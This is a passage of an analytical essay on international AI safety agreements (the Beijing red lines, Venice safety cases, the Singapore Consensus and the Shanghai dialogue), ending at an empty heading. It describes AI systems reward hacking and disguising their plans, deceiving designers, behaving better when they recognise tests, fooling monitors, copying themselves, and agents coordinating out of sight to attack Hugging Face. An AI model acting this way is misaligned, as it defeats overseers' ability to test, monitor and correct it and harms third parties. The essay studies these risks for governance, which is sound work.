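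The red line on deception protects the other four by ruling out any system that can "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood of crossing them. To check for this, testers would have to compare what the designers believe about a system with what is true, which the testers don't know if the deception works. They could deliberately train a model to hide an ability and see whether a second team finds it. That would measure the team's skill, but a model that learned to hide things by itself might do so differently. Such a model could arise by accident. Liu and colleagues found that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas. Because of the word "consistently", the red line also doesn't cover a system that misleads its designers only once, even though once might be enough.

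The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception are about what a system is able to do, while the one on power seeking is about what it does. A company can meet a rule about behaviour with safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. It is much less clear that safeguards satisfy a rule about ability, because the system can still have the ability when a safeguard blocks its use. The signatories did not settle whether a company must prove that its system lacks these abilities or only that safeguards prevent their use.

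### How Beijing meant to enforce them

Governments would register models and training runs above some level of computing power or capability. Including computing power as a criterion eases the problem with the Ditchley Park threshold, because a developer knows before training how many chips it will use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes these two kinds of threshold from a third, based on estimates of the risk itself. Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure but the weakest indicator of harm.

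National regulators would then adopt matching rules. To bring countries in, the signatories wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit finding that a country's regulations met the common standard. This would put pressure on a company that wants foreign customers, but much less on an army or a company that keeps its best model for its own research.

Developers would have to show through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the red lines. The signatories also wanted methods for measuring the lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. The Fudan announcement nine months later was bad news for this plan, because either a system had already crossed a line or researchers still lacked an agreed test that could refute the claim.

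Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that red lines could be enforced. One called checking compliance "a nightmare", and others thought it would take unjustifiable surveillance. Another worried that a line would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. Five clearly preferred compulsory reporting and monitoring to fixed limits. The interviewers had invited 182 people, so these numbers are weak evidence of wider opinion, but the reasons are good. They also support the Beijing demand for registration, which would be useful even if nobody agreed on the lines.

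To support their case, the signatories recalled that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe "in the depths of the Cold War". In the Noema magazine article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels draws a parallel with the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing together scientists from East and West in 1957. He credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

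The comparison is a good argument for holding the meetings, since scientists from hostile countries can sometimes talk when their governments can't, but it is a weaker guide to what the meetings could achieve. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Each side could also count missile silos from satellites and detect large test explosions with seismometers, but satellites can't count copies of a program. Six years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the test ban, a very long time in AI. Gardels presents the AI scientists as a disinterested counterweight to big technology companies, though the 2024 signatories included people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Anthropic.

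### AI safety as a public good

The third meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, with the Berggruen Institute as partner. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), it focused on ways to enforce the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) draws its main claim, that AI safety is a global public good, from economics.

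Nobody can be kept from enjoying a public good, and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. A low risk of AI catastrophe is also a public good, because preventing a disaster in one country protects everyone it would have reached elsewhere.

Markets supply too little of such goods. Suppose a safety method costs $10 billion to develop and would save each of five countries $3 billion in expected losses. The method is worth developing because the countries would save $15 billion in total, but none would save enough to pay for it alone, and each does best if the other four pay. A country that stood to save $12 billion would pay for the method even if the others didn't. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that great powers may sometimes be in that position.

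They also describe three ways in which countries' efforts can combine. In some cases the total matters, as with cuts in emissions. In others the result depends on the weakest link, as when a disease spreads from the one country that fails to watch for it. In the third kind, a single success is enough, as when one laboratory makes a discovery that everyone can use. AI safety has parts of each kind. A minimum standard for all developers is a weakest-link problem, because one careless country can undo the work of the rest. Finding a better way to inspect models is an example of the third kind, since the discovery could come from anywhere.

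Blomquist and colleagues detail several drawbacks of the public-good argument. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may feel less responsible. Research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, which gives rivals a reason not to share it. Describing the problem as a market failure also draws attention away from inequality and rights. The phrase "public good" is also easy to misunderstand. In *AI could soon be beyond our control*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) wrote in Fortune that governments should think of AI itself, rather than AI safety, as a global public good. That would be a reason to spread the technology, whereas the Venice signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of some models.

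The argument also works better for catastrophes that would cross borders than for local harms. When a hiring program turns down qualified women, for example, the harm falls on people in a particular place, and their own government can stop it without waiting for other countries. Accepting that AI safety is a *global* public good therefore means accepting a definition of safety that leaves out most present harms.

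### Emergency preparedness

The first of the three Venice proposals would have each state set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body would bring these authorities together and see that all states adopt a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and "tripwires". The signatories didn't define "tripwires", but the term usually means preset conditions that trigger a response, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability. Experts and the authorities would also write plans in advance for serious incidents.

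Over time the body could set standards for verification and tie market access to compliance, as in the Beijing plan. The news site Futurism found the statement strong on remedies but "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they would arise. This is fair, since the signatories mentioned loss of control and malicious use in one sentence and relied on the Beijing list for the rest. A contingency plan needs more detail about the risks, because an engineered virus and a runaway program would call for very different officials.

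### The safety assurance framework

Under the second proposal, states would set early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing on models below these thresholds, but would have to present a safety case for models above them. A safety case is the kind of structured argument that Bengio and his co-authors had recommended in *Science*. The Venice signatories wanted it to be quantitative.

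Researchers in Shanghai developed a similar idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which describes "yellow lines" that call for stricter checks before a model reaches a red line. The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied such lines to models from mid-2025 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming, but no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

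In a hypothetical case, a company has registered a new model that writes software, and the relevant red line is the one on self-copying. The national authority has set the early-warning threshold at 5 successes in 100 attempts to make a working copy on a second machine. The test takes place in a sealed network where the model has access to its own files. The model succeeds eight times, so the company has to write a safety case. If it had succeeded only twice, limited testing would have been enough.

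It argues that three things would all have to go wrong. It puts the chance that the model tries to copy itself during a year at 10 per cent, the chance that it then reaches its files at 1 per cent, and the chance that monitoring misses the copying at 5 per cent. Multiplied together, these give 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 a year. Suppose the authority accepts anything below 1 in 10,000. (The Venice signatories proposed no figure.)

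Independent auditors, with access to the company's staff, systems and records, look for the weak step. They notice that the 5 per cent figure comes from tests on ordinary misbehaviour. A model clever enough to reach its files may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor misses half of such cases, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit.

The company cannot easily show that its model is safe by running more tests. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even those prove little if the model can tell a trial from real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of tests and found them adequate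 for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The Venice signatories did not make this calculation, but they had also concluded that testing is limited, writing that it gives only a "coarse-grained" understanding of a model.

The signatories did not make clear enough what happens when a safety case fails. They wrote that states *could* require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. In a state without that requirement, an unconvincing safety case would not by itself block either one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies a firmer criterion to companies' own policies: a company should commit to pausing until it can show that its controls are sufficient.

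If the company repairs its monitoring and releases the model, it would still have to run automatic checks that the assumptions in the safety case hold. For example, if the case assumes that the model cannot rent computers and a customer connects it to a cloud account, the check should shut the model down.

The example also raises the ambiguity of "able" again. The company has argued that its safeguards will hold, but its own test showed that the model can copy itself once it has access to its own files. A good safety case may be enough if the Beijing red line concerns what the model can do in the place where it runs, but if the line concerns the model alone, the company should never have built it.

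### Verification

The third proposal is for research into ways of checking claims made by developers, and eventually by states. A government might want to know whether a rival has declared all its large training runs, but the rival will not open its data centres to foreign inspectors. The signatories therefore wanted methods that confirm a claim without revealing secrets. They suggested independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

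States, philanthropists and companies would pay for this through global funds. In the copy of the statement in the AGORA archive, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development. In the version that Gardels printed, they should eventually reach a third of that spending. The archived version defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, while the printed version defines it as a demonstration that the probability of harm is low. The archived definition is stricter, since a developer can convince a regulator without convincing scientists.

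### Human rights, ethics and the narrow list

On the three-level scale, the Venice statement scores "absent" for all eight present harms and the Beijing statement for seven. The exception is concentration of power, which the Beijing statement names on a generous reading, because its signatories wanted institutions to ensure that the benefits of AI "are shared broadly". Both statements omit false information, which the Ditchley Park signatories had named. The Beijing line on deception doesn't count because it protects only designers and regulators. Venice's "privacy-preserving" verification doesn't count as privacy because it protects the secrets of companies and states.

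This is surprising for Venice, given who signed. Mary Robinson had been United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yet the text does not mention human rights. The closest it comes to ethics is a suggestion that states give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like that of doctors and lawyers. Such a duty could reach well beyond catastrophes, since an engineer who knew that a product discriminated would also have to act. It is unknown whether Robinson or Zeng had anything to do with this suggestion. Robinson's involvement is doubtful because, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account, the scientists discussed the substance on the first day and she joined them on the second, when they presented the statement.

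The omission seems to reflect the meeting's purpose more than the participants' beliefs. Bengio, for example, also signed the Manhattan Declaration that month, a text by 21 researchers and policy specialists which, according to Blomquist and colleagues, calls for AI that safeguards "human rights, privacy, fairness, and dignity for all".

There is a good case for keeping the list narrow, because each addition gives someone another reason to refuse. Rival states can agree to limit something they both fear while disagreeing about almost everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere despite their differences over free speech. In a paper for the World Economic Forum, Russell and his co-authors wrote that a good red line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. Their longer list of candidates included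 discrimination, unauthorised surveillance and the release of private information, but they noted that the groups protected by discrimination law differ between countries.

Measurability can't explain why the Beijing list leaves out discrimination. By their own account, advice on weapons also fails the test of clarity, yet it is on the list. "Unduly" increasing one's power is surely no clearer than discrimination, and an auditor can count how often a face-recognition system misidentifies people from a particular group. The signatories chose by severity, which is defensible for a meeting about catastrophes.

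Some of the pressure to widen the list came from among its signatories. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues called the Beijing lines "somewhat ad hoc" and proposed four of their own. One of these, which they noted IDAIS had not addressed, would forbid AI to help anyone carry out mass surveillance, control or manipulation without consent. They allowed exceptions for actions with "societal approval", a phrase a government could interpret very broadly. Still, the proposal came from a Chinese signatory, so at least some people in China would probably have accepted such a line. Bengio, Russell and Zeng later supported the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines. Participants in another 2025 discussion put children's safety, human rights and justice alongside weapons and loss of control, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable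 AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), though the organisers did not claim full consensus.

One objection is that the five Beijing lines neglect people already harmed by AI. Every AI system could respect all five, and the wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft that Bender and Hanna described would continue. Governments could still address these harms under a narrow treaty. But the Venice signatories asked states for new authorities, incident reports and research funds in the name of "AI safety", and an official following their text would have no reason to use any of these to help those victims.

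There is also a practical argument for including them. Blomquist and colleagues observe that international rules on nuclear power, aviation and food grew out of national responses to local accidents. An authority that investigates ordinary AI failures every week would learn how to collect reports, question companies and shut down a faulty system before it had to do so in a catastrophe.

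## April to June 2025: the first Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, seven months after the Venice meeting, the government of Singapore hosted a conference on what AI safety researchers should study. The reasons were partly diplomatic. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, the United States and Britain had refused to sign a joint declaration on inclusive, ethical and safe AI. Max Tegmark, who helped write the Singapore report, said that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, Euronews).

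More than a hundred people from 11 countries met for one day, on 26 April, to discuss the planning committee's draft. The committee had drawn on the International AI Safety Report and thirteen other documents, including research plans from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, surveys by Chinese researchers, and the *Science* paper of 2024. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) was published on 8 May, and a version on the preprint server arXiv followed in June. The paper covers nearly sixty research topics and appeared only twelve days after the meeting, so most of its contents probably came from the draft.

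The Singapore Consensus noted that "alignment" in practice refers to behaviour, so an aligned system is one that does what people intended. Researchers often use the word to mean that an AI's goals and values match those of its makers, but scientists largely don't know whether present systems have coherent goals. With the behavioural definition, participants could support alignment research without agreeing on whether language models have goals.

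The report covers three areas: risk assessment, development and control. These areas follow the principle of defence in depth, in which one layer of protection may catch a fault that another misses.

### Risk assessment

Assessing a risk means estimating how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Companies and regulators already base expensive decisions on such estimates, but the tests behind them are often unreliable. For instance, studies of a model's values have reached very different results because of simple choices in how they were set up. Tegmark and colleagues wanted tests that different organisations can repeat and that developers can't prepare their models for. They also wanted researchers to develop technical "red lines", which could supply the tests that the Beijing list lacked.

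The Singapore Consensus has a section on measurement, which it calls metrology. A test for deception, for example, may measure a quirk in the questions instead of deception, work in the laboratory but not in real use, or count honest mistakes as lies. More precise measurement would allow regulators to set smaller safety margins.

The *Science* paper had already warned that tests can miss dangerous abilities. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a system that consistently told users how to build bombs if they asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release.

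Laboratory tests also don't show how a system affects its users, so the report recommends field tests, which are studies with real users. In an uplift study, researchers give an AI system to one group and not to another, then compare how well the two groups do a task such as planning a cyberattack. A study of how a chatbot affects its users' mental health could proceed like a drug trial, starting with a small, controlled group and expanding as researchers learn about the side effects.

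Forecasting is for harms that haven't happened yet. The Singapore Consensus borrows from the International AI Safety Report the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may turn out to be useless but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Nuclear engineers deal with this by tracing the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimating the probability of each step. AI developers rarely use these methods, and the Consensus recommends that they learn them.

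Outside auditors need a way to test a model without being able to copy it, and without the company learning which questions they ask. The Singapore Consensus calls this "double-blindness" and considers it feasible, though the engineering still has to be done. It also calls for research on the organisations around AI systems, because even a very good test will achieve little if an engineer who notices worrying behaviour has no way to reach senior managers.

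The Singapore Consensus did not require participants to agree on how likely loss of control is, and it acknowledges that experts disagree. Some think it implausible within the next several years, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. The report calls for researchers to estimate the probability that each control strategy works, as an MIT group had begun to do for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. According to the report, the systems of early 2025 were not capable enough to escape human control. A year later, Casper and Mindermann described AI behaviour that undermines control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

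### Development

The development area follows the steps of ordinary safety engineering. Developers specify what a system should do, check that this is what people need, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification.

A clinic that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions might specify that patients should rate the answers highly. Checking the specification, which engineers call validation, would show that this is the wrong goal, because patients may prefer comforting answers to true ones. Without this check, engineers could build a chatbot that meets the specification but tells people with chest pains not to worry.

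AI systems have already exploited loose specifications. One system that was being scored on programming tests wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and found ways to pass without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to disguise them. Researchers working on "assistance games" instead try to build systems that are uncertain about what the user wants and have to find out.

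Even when everyone knows what a system should do, building one that does it is hard. Researchers have found that harmful material in the training data sometimes makes the finished system less safe and sometimes safer, so they would need to learn which effect to expect before they could filter it well. Developers also want robust systems, which behave as intended even when someone tries to make them fail. Robustness is hardest to achieve in open-weight models, because a few dozen training steps on harmful data often undo the best protections available. Closed models have a related problem, because outsiders can copy a model's abilities by training a new one to imitate it.

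Tegmark and colleagues distinguish dishonesty from incompetence in a system that makes a false statement. The system is dishonest if it has itself assessed the statement as false. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by examining the model's internals. When they can't, "honesty" has no testable meaning for that system. The report also covers model editing, which corrects one fault, such as a tendency to flatter users, without retraining the whole model.

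Another option is to leave out abilities that a system doesn't need. The Singapore Consensus divides ability into autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at that one task but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower works by itself but isn't intelligent or general. Developers could therefore build a capable assistant that doesn't act on its own, or remove dangerous knowledge from one that does.

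The most ambitious proposals aim to prove that an AI system will behave as specified. Engineers can sometimes prove that a piece of software will always meet its specification, given certain assumptions, but they can't do this with a neural network whose workings nobody understands. The Singapore Consensus therefore proposes that researchers turn parts of what a network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. This won't work for everything a network learns, just as a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that captures how she recognises her mother. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that such methods can't yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

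Verifying a finished system therefore depends mostly on testing it and looking inside it. Testers have to consider how systems interact, because a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may not be safe among other self-driving cars. They also can't rely on a system's own explanations, since language models have given logical arguments for answers they actually took from a hint, such as the correct answer always being B. To find out whether a safety method works, researchers can build a model with a known fault and see whether the method detects it. The Singapore Consensus compares this to giving mice a disease to study a treatment.

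### Control

Control begins once developers have built a system. It covers watching what the system does, intervening when something goes wrong, and limiting the damage if intervention fails. The simplest example is a filter that checks a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. Off-switches can be more complicated, because if a system is driving a car, something else has to take over the driving when it is switched off.

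The division between development and control depends on what counts as the system. If the filter is part of the system, designing it is development. If the system is only the language model, the filter is a means of controlling it from outside. (The caption to the report's diagram puts the filter under risk assessment in one of these cases, which looks like a slip.)

Systems more capable than the people in charge of them raise harder questions. One, also raised in the *Science* paper, is how people can check work they couldn't do themselves, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems they trust. Another is how to build systems that accept correction. The Singapore Consensus cites a principle from cybernetics that a controller must generally be at least as complex as what it controls. If the principle applies here, human attention and speed limit how capable a system people can keep under control.

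The report also covers monitoring of AI across society, because no company can see everything that happens to its models once they are in use. Researchers could develop marks that identify AI-generated images, ways for websites to verify which AI agent is visiting them, and shared records of serious incidents. A short final part covers societal resilience, such as making hospitals and information systems harder to disrupt. It also mentions how institutions might adapt if AI systems come to act as autonomous entities, or are even recognized as such. Casper and Mindermann made resilience a fourth area in 2026.

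### Areas of mutual interest

Tegmark and colleagues identified AI research topics worth sharing even with a competitor, since rivals will not share everything they know. They call these topics "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. They reason that an accident damages the whole industry, while most safety information gives a competitor little advantage. Tegmark told Davies that companies want to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce".

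The report marks four such areas: thresholds for unacceptable risk, some tests for dangerous capabilities, incident records, and assessments of how well companies manage risk. None is in the development category, which makes sense because companies compete over better methods of building AI.

The comparison with aviation only partly supports the argument. Air crashes are hard to hide, and governments investigate them whether or not the manufacturer cooperates. An AI company that discovers a dangerous fault during testing can keep quiet about it, and fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to. An army may even want an ability that others consider dangerous.

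*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), which the Singapore Consensus cites for the idea, gives a better comparison. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. America was safer if Soviet weapons had such locks, and it could explain the early designs without revealing anything sensitive about its own weapons.

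Bucknall and colleagues examined the risks of rivals cooperating on AI safety. The work might make everyone's AI more capable, as training on human feedback did, or help the country that is behind catch up. It might reveal secrets, since a joint study of how AI could attack the power grid would require each side to describe its own grid. A participant might also hide a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

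By these standards, they judged two kinds of work easier than the rest. One is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly means recording what all sides already know. The other is research on verification mechanisms, which are ways to confirm what a company or state claims about its AI. (In the Singapore report, "verification" usually means checking that a system meets its specification.) The parties can check such claims without giving away secrets if they agree in advance on what to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew unarmed planes over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

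They thought shared infrastructure and evaluations would be harder. Measuring the most a model can do requires drawing out its best performance, and the techniques for this can also make the model more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products.

The Singapore report does list "risk evaluations" among the promising areas for cooperation, but it makes an exception for methods that draw out more dangerous abilities, which it says could be sensitive to share. For example, a laboratory can warn others that a new model helps criminals without explaining how it got the model to do so.

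Bucknall and colleagues considered only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later research, so their findings don't show which areas are worth the effort. For example, rivals could safely agree on a protocol that is too vague to have any effect.

### What the scope leaves out

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research, "excluding AI policy research", and focuses mainly on general-purpose AI. It describes technical solutions as "necessary" but "not sufficient" for safety.

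In the essay *Strengthening global AI Safety*, two officials at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority support the report, which the authority's staff had helped to write. But they argue that research must take regional needs into account and that Southeast Asia must also deal with areas of governance beyond research. Singapore had organised a separate exercise with its neighbours to test AI models for regional languages and values.

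The restriction to general-purpose AI excludes several of the harms that Bender and Hanna described, such as wrongful arrests based on specialised face-recognition software. The exclusion of policy research also removes the most likely remedies. But some harms of this kind remain within the scope. A company that asks a chatbot to rank job applicants is using general-purpose AI, and a method for detecting whether the chatbot marks down women would be technical research.

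In *What Is AI Safety?*, a paper from the same month, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a much wider field that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that defining safety by the catastrophes future systems might cause and treating it as a branch of safety engineering both sideline work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They think the field's boundaries matter because they influence who receives funding and whom governments consult.

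The Singapore Consensus calls for research on both "present impacts" and future ones. It adopts a "classic safety engineering framework", but this need not exclude bias from safety research. For example, if a chatbot ranks job applicants unfairly because its specification was to imitate past hiring decisions, someone should notice the problem during validation.

### Present harms and disagreement over values

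A search of the report for the eight harms on the three-level scale gives the following readings.

| Harm | Reading | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | absent | "biases" only in technical senses |
| Labour | named | a topic for field tests |
| Privacy | named | a topic for field tests, and a difficulty in tracking how people use AI |
| False information | research priority | research on honesty and on identifying AI-generated content |
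| Sexual abuse imagery | named | "deepfakes" and "illegal content", without mention of sexual abuse |
| Mental health | named | a topic for field tests |
| Environmental cost | absent | "environment" only as an AI system's surroundings |
| Concentration of power | named | "market concentration" as a topic for field tests |

Most of the "named" readings come from a single sentence, which says that field tests include studying effects on "deepfakes, labour, inequality, market concentration, misinformation, polarisation, privacy, mental health, and education". The table treats field testing as the research priority and these items as examples of what a field test might measure, although one could argue that the sentence makes each of them a priority. Mental health comes closest to that higher reading, since the Singapore Consensus returns to it when explaining how such a study could work.

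By comparison, the report outlines a research programme for false information. It describes several methods for identifying AI-generated content, notes that people can defeat them by tampering, and identifies what researchers should improve. The same methods apply to deepfakes, but they would do little for the victim of a pornographic one, who suffers even if every viewer knows the image is fake.

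Some of the Singapore Consensus's proposals could threaten privacy. It calls for companies to watch for users who may be planning harm, with few false alarms. It warns that this monitoring could hinder legitimate safety testers and that bad actors could evade it, but it doesn't mention the privacy of the other users whose conversations companies would scan. It does call "privacy preservation" a key challenge for a related activity, studying patterns in how people use AI.

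The report's omission of discrimination is hard to explain. Its writers knew about the issue, because one of their thirteen starting documents was a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models*, which lists discrimination first among its risks and also includes environmental harm. Another was the *Science* paper, which called for methods to reduce bias. The report also cites two papers that Bender and Hanna co-wrote, as sources on the weaknesses of benchmarks and the difficulty of managing training data. Rivalry between states is not a good explanation either, because when Bucknall and colleagues looked for evaluations that rivals could work on without revealing sensitive information, their example was testing whether a model produces "false or biased content".

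The Singapore Consensus kept the other half of the *Science* paper's item on inclusive AI, about whose values AI should follow, and gave it its own research programme. It calls disagreement between people about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggests looking for procedures that people accept even when they dislike the result, as voters accept an election. Researchers could draw on social choice theory, or let a system adapt to each user within limits. A separate item, "ethical and legal alignment", is about making sure that a specification respects the law and ethical principles, so that a system that meets it benefits society.

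This research would not replace work on discrimination. If a hundred users vote on how a chatbot should treat regional accents, the ninety who have the standard accent could choose a rule that makes the chatbot misunderstand the other ten. The vote would be fair by the usual standards, but those ten would get a worse product. The item on ethics could cover such a case, but it doesn't mention unequal treatment.

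### Whether the report sets priorities

The organisers wanted research areas that people "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised", according to the Singapore Conference on AI's web page about the Consensus. The report does better at identifying areas of agreement than at prioritising them. Its nearly sixty labelled topics are arranged by stage in the life of an AI system, not by urgency. It lists interpretability, off-switches and the labelling of AI-generated images as needing work but doesn't indicate which to fund first. It calls for "accelerated investment" without naming an amount, whereas the Ditchley Park signatories and the *Science* authors had asked for a third of research budgets.

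In *Expert Survey*, from the same month, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) noted that overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, don't explicitly rank research directions. To rank them, they invited 515 researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 technical areas from 1 to 5, and 53 did so. Respondents rated importance by whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25.

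Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests for weapons-related capabilities came second with 20.22, and tests for deception and similar behaviour third with 20.19. Some areas, including several kinds of computer security, scored high on importance but low on tractability because they would need more money and time. The Singapore report doesn't provide that information, which the minister could use.

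But the ranking is fragile, because respondents rated only areas they knew and just three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have fallen to 4.67 and its score to about 19.8, putting it third. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional. Their definition of importance also gives more weight to disasters than to harms that are small for each victim, so a similar survey about discrimination might have needed a different question.

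*Strengthening global AI Safety*, by Singapore officials, describes the Singapore Consensus as "not merely a list of ideas" but a shared research agenda and a common language for countries that want to work together. The report does leave out policy, narrow AI and research whose only purpose is to make AI more powerful. Defence in depth is also a possible argument against ranking the research areas. If safety depends on several layers, funding only the top-ranked one leaves the others weak, and the best use of the next dollar depends on what others are already funding.

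These are good reasons not to publish a single ranking, but they don't rule out saying which layers are weakest. The writers also knew of a suitable method, because they recommend Delphi, which uses rounds of ratings, for assessing risks that haven't yet occurred. If the organisers had asked their hundred participants to rate the topics anonymously, they would have had about twice as many respondents as O'Brien and colleagues. In 2026 Casper and Mindermann did single out three priorities as critical, though without publishing ratings.

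## July 2025 and April 2026: the Shanghai and London dialogues

Eleven weeks after the first Singapore Consensus came out, the IDAIS scientists met for the fourth time, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. The Safe AI Forum ran the meeting with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. It ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened in the same city. The participants presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Ensuring Alignment and Human Control of Advanced AI Systems* (2025) is about AI systems that work against the people who build them. The London meeting, nine months later, dealt with people who use AI to attack others.

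### The claim that some systems already resist control

The Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about the conference, says that much of the statement echoed earlier ones but that this sentence was new, because the earlier texts had placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so the organisation isn't neutral, but its comparison is accurate. The signatories at Ditchley Park had written only that future systems might escape control.

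A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is how readily it does so without instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the two as separate conditions for loss of control. A system that could deceive its makers but never does is no threat to their control, and one that tries but always fails is not much of one.

The signatories gave several examples and case studies, and the discussions behind the statement centred on deception. By then researchers and AI companies had reported models that seemed to notice a test and behave better during it, and others that lied about what they had done or tried to prevent their own replacement. Many of these cases came from staged situations that tempted the system to deceive. Such cases are good evidence that a system can deceive, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary work.

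The signatories' claim about present systems is also narrower than their prediction that "advanced future AI systems may deceive humans and escape our control". Getting round one safety measure is far from escaping control altogether. Casper and Mindermann drew the same distinction a year later, saying the evidence was about "specific component capabilities" and not about systems that could cause a full loss of control.

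Better evidence of propensity came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The test involved hacking, but Hugging Face was not an intended target, and nobody had staged the situation to see whether the agents would attack it. The incident fell short of the loss of control that the signatories feared, but it makes their sentence about "capability and propensity" seem less exaggerated than it might have in 2025.

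### Safety assurance when models recognise tests

The signatories wanted governments to require safety assurance from developers of advanced models. IDAIS describes this as rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and monitoring before and after release. *WAIC 2025* (2025), an article posted by a media account on the Chinese web portal NetEase, reports that developers would also have to undergo outside assessments, be able to switch a model off at any time, and disclose risks. The article is a weak source, but all three measures resemble demands from the earlier dialogues.

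Monitoring after release matters more here than in the Venice safety assurance framework, because the evidence in Shanghai gives a reason to distrust tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only about 1 of every 10,000 trials. If they run 3,000 trials, they have roughly a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failures. By the usual statistical rule, they would then be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, although the rate in real tasks is exactly 1 in 1,000. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't help, since the model recognises those too.

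Monitoring real use avoids this, but someone has to look at what the model does for its users, and the model may already have done some damage by the time they notice a problem. A switch that works at any time limits that damage if the model runs on the company's own computers. It does little for an open-weight model, for the same reason that the shutdown rule at Ditchley Park was hard to apply.

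### Red lines for behaviour

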